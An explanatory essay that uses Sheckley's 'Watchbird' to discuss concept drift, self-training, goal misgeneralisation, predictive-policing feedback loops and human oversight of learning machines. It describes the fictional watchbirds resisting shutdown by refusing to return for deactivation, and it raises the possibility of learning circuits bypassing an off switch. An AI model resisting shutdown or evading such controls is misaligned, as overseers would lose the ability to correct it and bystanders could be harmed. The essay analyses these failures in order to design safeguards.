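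A company may also be liable for doing nothing. American law, like English law, imposes no general duty to rescue, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot company isn't a therapist, and Van Rootselaar's conversations may not have identified a victim. But OpenAI had staff who read the conversations and a procedure for calling the police, so a court might find that it had taken on part of a therapist's role.

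In Sheckley's story, responsibility is easier to trace than the characters' confusion suggests. Macintyre's team wrote "living organism" into the definition of murder, Gelsen built machines whose circuits he understood only in general terms, and the government's representative approved them after hearing a warning about moral danger. Sparrow's argument is most persuasive in the tired driver's case, because nobody told the watchbirds that a car was alive. Even there, somebody decided to let the machines exchange new ideas about murder unmonitored, and nobody set a limit on how many innocent people they could hit before being grounded.

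## Letting the definition change after deployment

A definition of murder that works when a machine is deployed will probably go out of date. Doctors may invent something as unforeseen as the ventilator was, and Parliament may change the law. A machine built in 1990 with Coke's rule that the victim must die within a year and a day would have misclassified some killings by 1998.

A machine that updates its own definition might avoid this, but the definition could then change in ways nobody wanted. *Concept drift* is a change over time in what a system counts as an instance of a concept, and the watchbirds are an extreme example.

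### How the watchbirds' definition grew

Macintyre tells Gelsen that to stop every killer, a watchbird must "search out new definitions of murder". But catching Greco, who doesn't give off the brain wave, required only new *signs* of murder, such as a man waiting with his hand on a gun. What Greco does is murder under any ordinary definition. Macintyre's team let the machines revise both the signs and the definition, and the learning then went round in a loop:

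1. A watchbird finds an act that fits condition two, the broad definition of murder.
2. It stores what it observed as new facts about murder.
3. It sends those facts to all the other watchbirds.
4. They look for acts with similar features, find more of them, and store those too.

Nothing in this loop can show that a case was a mistake. The watchbirds use the definition to pick out examples, which then seem to confirm it. After the attack on the slaughterman, nobody told the watchbirds they were wrong, and Sheckley mentions no way of doing so.

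The outcome of an intervention doesn't correct them either. If a watchbird stuns a man who is raising a gun, he doesn't fire, whether or not he was going to. A mistaken intervention therefore looks just like a successful one unless somebody investigates.

In the story, the watchbirds share what they learn, which helped them catch Greco but also makes this problem worse, because every machine receives the mistake at once. If each machine learned alone, a mistake would affect only the people near it, and engineers could notice that it behaved differently from the rest.

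The phrase "living organism" grew as follows:

| What the watchbirds protect | Why it seemed to qualify | Who gets stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and crops | They are living organisms in the ordinary sense | Slaughterman, hunter, farmer |
| Watchbirds | They perform most of the functions of living organisms | Engineer switching one off |
| Cars and radios | They are working machines, as watchbirds are | Driver turning off his engine |
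| The Earth | Sheckley doesn't explain | Farmer ploughing a field |

The machines came to count cars as living organisms because they compared each new case with the last one they had accepted instead of with the original examples. A watchbird is somewhat like an animal, and a car is somewhat like a watchbird, but a car is not much like an animal. If someone had asked the engineers at the start whether "living organism" included cars, they would surely have said no.

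### A rising murder count

The wider definition also distorted the watchbirds' measure of their success. Suppose a region has 100 violent attacks on people a month, and the watchbirds reduce them to 25 but also start counting 2,000 slaughtered animals and 900 caught fish a month as murders. Their monthly total is now 2,925, about 29 times the original figure, although attacks on people have fallen by three-quarters.

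The watchbirds wrongly treated a rise like this as failure and turned to lethal shocks, which their original directives allowed as a last resort. The shocks couldn't bring the count down for long, because the watchbirds were still adding new kinds of murder to their definition.

Engineers could easily have prevented this mistake by storing the definition's version with each count and comparing only counts made under the same version. Police statistics need similar care, since recorded assaults can rise simply because officers start recording minor incidents.

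### Why switching one off became murder

When the government orders a temporary shutdown, the manufacturers find that they have no central control. Engineers have to switch off each watchbird individually when it returns to the factory for its weekly check-up. Monroe, one of the manufacturers, switches off about a quarter of its machines this way. Gelsen works out that the remaining watchbirds must have compared the shutdowns with what they knew about murder and concluded that they were living organisms too.

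Once watchbirds count as living organisms, switching one off meets condition two, because one living organism is stopping the functions of another. The watchbirds therefore no longer come back for repairs. They still have an order to return, but the order to preserve life overrides it.

Gelsen protests that the machines have no sense of self-preservation. He may well be right, but a general duty to protect living organisms has the same effect once the watchbirds count themselves as living. A clause in the definition excluding watchbirds from living organisms would have helped only if the learning circuits couldn't change it.

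### Learning from one's own answers

In *self-training*, engineers train a program on its own answers. People label some examples, the program labels many more, and the engineers retrain it on both sets. This often improves a program when human labels are expensive, but it can turn an early error into a training example.

Suppose a program scores acts from 0 to 100 by how closely they resemble murder, and people give it examples of murder that score 80 or more. The program labels any act within 5 points of an example as murder and adds that act to its examples. If there are acts at every score, the lowest example falls to 75 after one round and 70 after two. After 16 rounds it reaches 0, and the program labels every act as murder.

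Engineers normally supply examples of both murder and harmless acts. If people also label acts that score 40 or less as harmless, and that label spreads upwards as fast as the murder label spreads downwards, the two meet at 60 and stop. This is much better, but if surgery scores 70, the program still labels it murder, and further rounds won't correct it. The watchbirds seem to have had no examples of harmless acts. Macintyre's late idea of telling them that some things only look like murder would have supplied some.

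A program can also learn the wrong thing when every label is correct. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Fetching the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward, so training hadn't distinguished between them. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

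A watchbird trained only on armed robberies might learn to stop anyone who points a gun, including a police officer protecting a hostage. More examples of robberies wouldn't reveal the problem, and freezing the definition at deployment wouldn't fix it, because the machine would already have learned the wrong rule.

### Police patrols and balls in an urn

A system's records can lead to errors even if its definition of crime never changes. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines software that sends police to places where past records show the most crime. Officers then find more crime in those places because they are there to see it, and the software uses the new records to plan the next patrols.

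Their simplest model has one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Nobody records crime in the area the officer didn't visit.

Suppose the urn starts with 10 balls for each area. A visit has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B. In the first 100 days, the officer makes about 50 visits to each and finds about 5 crimes in A and 5.5 in B. B's share of the balls rises from 50 to 50.8 per cent, so the officer visits B slightly more often in the next 100 days and records slightly more crimes there.

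B has 52.4 per cent of the crime, so its share of the visits should settle at the same figure. On average, the share of visits passes that figure after about 330 days and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that the officer eventually goes only to B.

However, with these numbers, and ignoring chance, B would take nearly 800 years to reach even two-thirds of the visits. Early luck matters much more over any period a police force would plan for. If the two areas had identical crime rates and the urn started with one ball for each, every possible long-run split of the visits would be equally likely.

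The loop can run much faster under other conditions. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, the researchers used higher crime rates and let old records gradually disappear. Of the two areas simulated, the one with more crime should have received 56.7 per cent of the police. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending all of them to that area. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

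Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to how often police visit an area. Suppose two areas both have a 10 per cent crime rate, and officers spend 90 days in the first and 10 in the second. They find 9 crimes in the first and 1 in the second. If the software discards 90 per cent of the first area's records and 10 per cent of the second's, it keeps an average of 0.9 from each, so the areas correctly appear equal. The remedy worked in their simulations, but they warn that it may fail if the crimes police find or residents report don't reflect the true rates.

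Watchbirds that gathered wherever they had recorded murders would need a similar correction. The correction would adjust for where they had looked, but not for what they classified as murder. If most of the recorded murders were caught fish, the corrected records would accurately show where people fish.

### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical studies

People can also widen a concept without intending to. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested what happens when the thing people are looking for becomes rare. In each experiment, Harvard students judged a long series of items one at a time. For some of them, the researchers reduced the share of clear instances partway through:

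| Question | Students | Judgments each | Clear instances, start to end | What students began to include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | Purplish dots |
| Is this person a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% | More neutral faces |
| Should this study be rejected? | 84 | 240 | 33% to 4% | Ethically ambiguous studies |

One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching. Students who saw few clearly unethical proposals became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. Those whose mix of proposals stayed constant didn't change their standards in any of the three experiments.

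The researchers tested the effect in four more experiments with dots. It persisted when they told students that blue dots would become rarer, when the drop was sudden, and when they asked students to stay consistent and offered $10 bonuses to the five who were most consistent. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue.

Later studies suggest that the effect depends heavily on whether people are told if their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with 51 people in the main analysis. When blue dots became rare, people widened "blue" if they got no feedback, but narrowed it if the computer marked every answer right or wrong. With rounded and bumpy shapes, people widened the category only if they did the task without feedback first. Those who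 had already received feedback kept their stricter standard.

Other attempts have produced mixed results:

- FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on a site that coordinates replications, has a comment from March 2026 by a researcher who reproduced the first dot result. A student's attempt to repeat the experiment online failed.
- Clearer Thinking failed to replicate a related study, in which women who saw more thin bodies became readier to call others overweight. Its report warns that both studies showed too few of the bodies for which the effect was most likely.
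- McDonagh and Sweeny (2025), in *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes*, varied how common angry faces were and found no change in people's bias towards seeing anger.
- Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, had experts and novices look for abnormal blood cells. Without feedback, neither group showed much of a shift.

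*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in practical search tasks, where withholding feedback stops people from becoming too strict but doesn't reliably make them too lenient. The widening is therefore probably weaker and less general than the first results suggested, but still real when people get no feedback and the concept has unclear boundaries, which is true of "suspicious behaviour" but mostly not of "gun".

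In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor tested a small neural network that processes items in sequence. They trained it on 500 items split evenly between two categories, then on 500 in which one category was rare. On a test where that category was still rare, the network recognised only 61 per cent of its members, compared with nearly all of the common category's. It had narrowed the rare category, the opposite of what Levari's students did.

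This doesn't show that machines are immune to widening. The network received correct labels throughout its training, so it was more like the people who got feedback. It was also tiny, and Albrecht and Spektor accept that more complex systems might behave differently. A machine that learns from its own labels, as the watchbirds do, would need a separate test.

Sheckley attributes the watchbirds' changing definition of murder to machines extending loosely defined terms, not to a shortage of murderers, although violent crime had already fallen by three-quarters when the first complaint arrived. The experiments are more relevant to the people who would supervise a watchbird. As real attacks became rarer, reviewers might start approving alerts about pushing and shouting. Telling them the right answers could instead make them miss real attacks.

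One remedy is to mix in practice cases. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which searchers had short periods of frequent targets, with feedback, between long periods when targets were rare. The searchers remained more willing to report a target after the short periods ended.

### How courts and legislatures change a definition

In 1970, California's Supreme Court had to decide whether a man who attacked his pregnant former wife, causing a stillbirth, could be tried for murdering the fetus. The murder statute covered the killing of a "human being". In *Keeler v. Superior Court*, the court refused to extend those words to a fetus, partly because the man had no fair warning that they covered one. It said that only the legislature could make that change. The legislature added the fetus to the statute later that year, but the new wording applied only to later killings.

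The watchbirds also extended the class of victims, but they applied the change immediately and without announcing it. The driver who reached for his ignition key had heard on the radio how they treat people who resist them, but he had no reason to think the watchbirds now counted his car as alive.

Courts also extend definitions sometimes, and their extensions can be wrong. The trial judge in *Woollin* in effect widened the definition of murder by using the phrase "substantial risk", but the judge's words were on record, so Woollin's lawyers could challenge them, and the correction applied to later cases too. No similar process identified the watchbirds' errors. Legislatures can also repeal a rule that has lasted for centuries, as Parliament did with felony murder in 1957.

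These safeguards are slow and incomplete. The Law Commission recommended reforming the law of murder in 2006, and its next final report isn't due until 2028. Appeals correct only mistakes that somebody challenges, and a reversal can't undo the years a prisoner has served.

### Freezing the definition

A designer can prevent a machine from learning after deployment, as the French did in their Olympic trial. Test results then remain valid as long as the machine's surroundings stay similar, and a court can find out which rule the machine applied on a particular day. People can still adjust the settings, and the Comité d'évaluation called calibration before use crucial.

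However, a machine with a frozen definition repeats its mistakes. It will flag the same cleaner's bucket every morning until someone changes the settings, and it will miss weapons and methods that nobody anticipated. Freezing also preserves any errors in the original definition. Condition two would have led watchbirds to attack surgeons even without their learning circuits, as long as they still searched for acts that met the condition.

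### Reviewing each update

A designer can instead allow changes that people have approved. Engineers would write down the proposed change and the reason for it, then test it on the held-back cases. They could also run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, without letting it trigger shocks, and examine every case where the results differ. They would then find errors, such as flagging fishermen, before a machine shocked anyone because of them.

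Changes that add targets should probably be reviewed more strictly than changes that remove them. After the first slaughterhouse report, Gelsen's engineers could have excluded slaughterhouses the same day and reviewed the exclusion afterwards. Quick exclusions are also risky, because a murderer might take advantage of one.

Review takes skilled staff, and the machine keeps making known mistakes while they work. The reviewers' standards may drift, so they need to check their judgments against old cases with settled answers. Someone also has to apply each new rule to old cases where doing so still matters, as with OpenAI's looser criteria for contacting the police.

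### Learning continuously

Continuous learning adapts fastest and is the hardest of these options to control. It needs at least three safeguards.

One safeguard is a fixed test set that the machine never learns from. Engineers would run it after every change, or at least every day, and ground the machine if it failed. A test with a surgeon and a slaughterman would have exposed the watchbirds' changed definition in the first week, but nobody would have thought to include a man turning off his car. A limit on the number of people a machine may shock in a week could detect some changes that the test misses, since each new kind of "murder" gave the watchbirds more people to shock. If the limit is too low, though, the machine will stop working during a real wave of violence.

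The test set also has to cover ordinary murders, because a program can lose old knowledge as it gains new. A watchbird that learned to leave surgeons alone might become worse at recognising stabbings. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) studies learning and forgetting in language models and finds that forgetting correlates with the structure of the internal circuits that represent a concept.

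The second safeguard is a log of every change, with its source and a copy of the previous version. Engineers could then trace the idea that cars are alive to the machine that first sent it and restore an earlier definition on every machine. However, a change to millions of numerical weights is hard to interpret, so engineers may be able to tell from the log when the definition changed but not why.

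The third is an off switch that does not depend on the machine's definition of murder. For example, a watchbird's power supply could require a new code from the factory every day, and the machine would land safely if none arrived. The circuit that checks the code must be separate from the learning circuits, or they might learn to bypass it. This switch would work even if the watchbirds did not return to the factory when recalled, but a fault at the factory or an attack on it could ground all of them.

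A machine that can use force should probably be allowed to learn new signs of murder, with these safeguards, but any change to its definition of murder should require human review. The system could then learn Greco's habits quickly, but it could not start classifying cars as living organisms without someone's approval. People would still have to check the new signs, because a wrong one can also lead the machine to shock someone.

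If watchbirds prevent murders, grounding them whenever a test fails means that some people will be murdered who would otherwise have lived. In the imaginary city with 50 murders a year, a week without watchbirds would mean about one more murder. An official deciding whether to ground a possibly faulty machine would need to know how many people the fault was likely to hurt.
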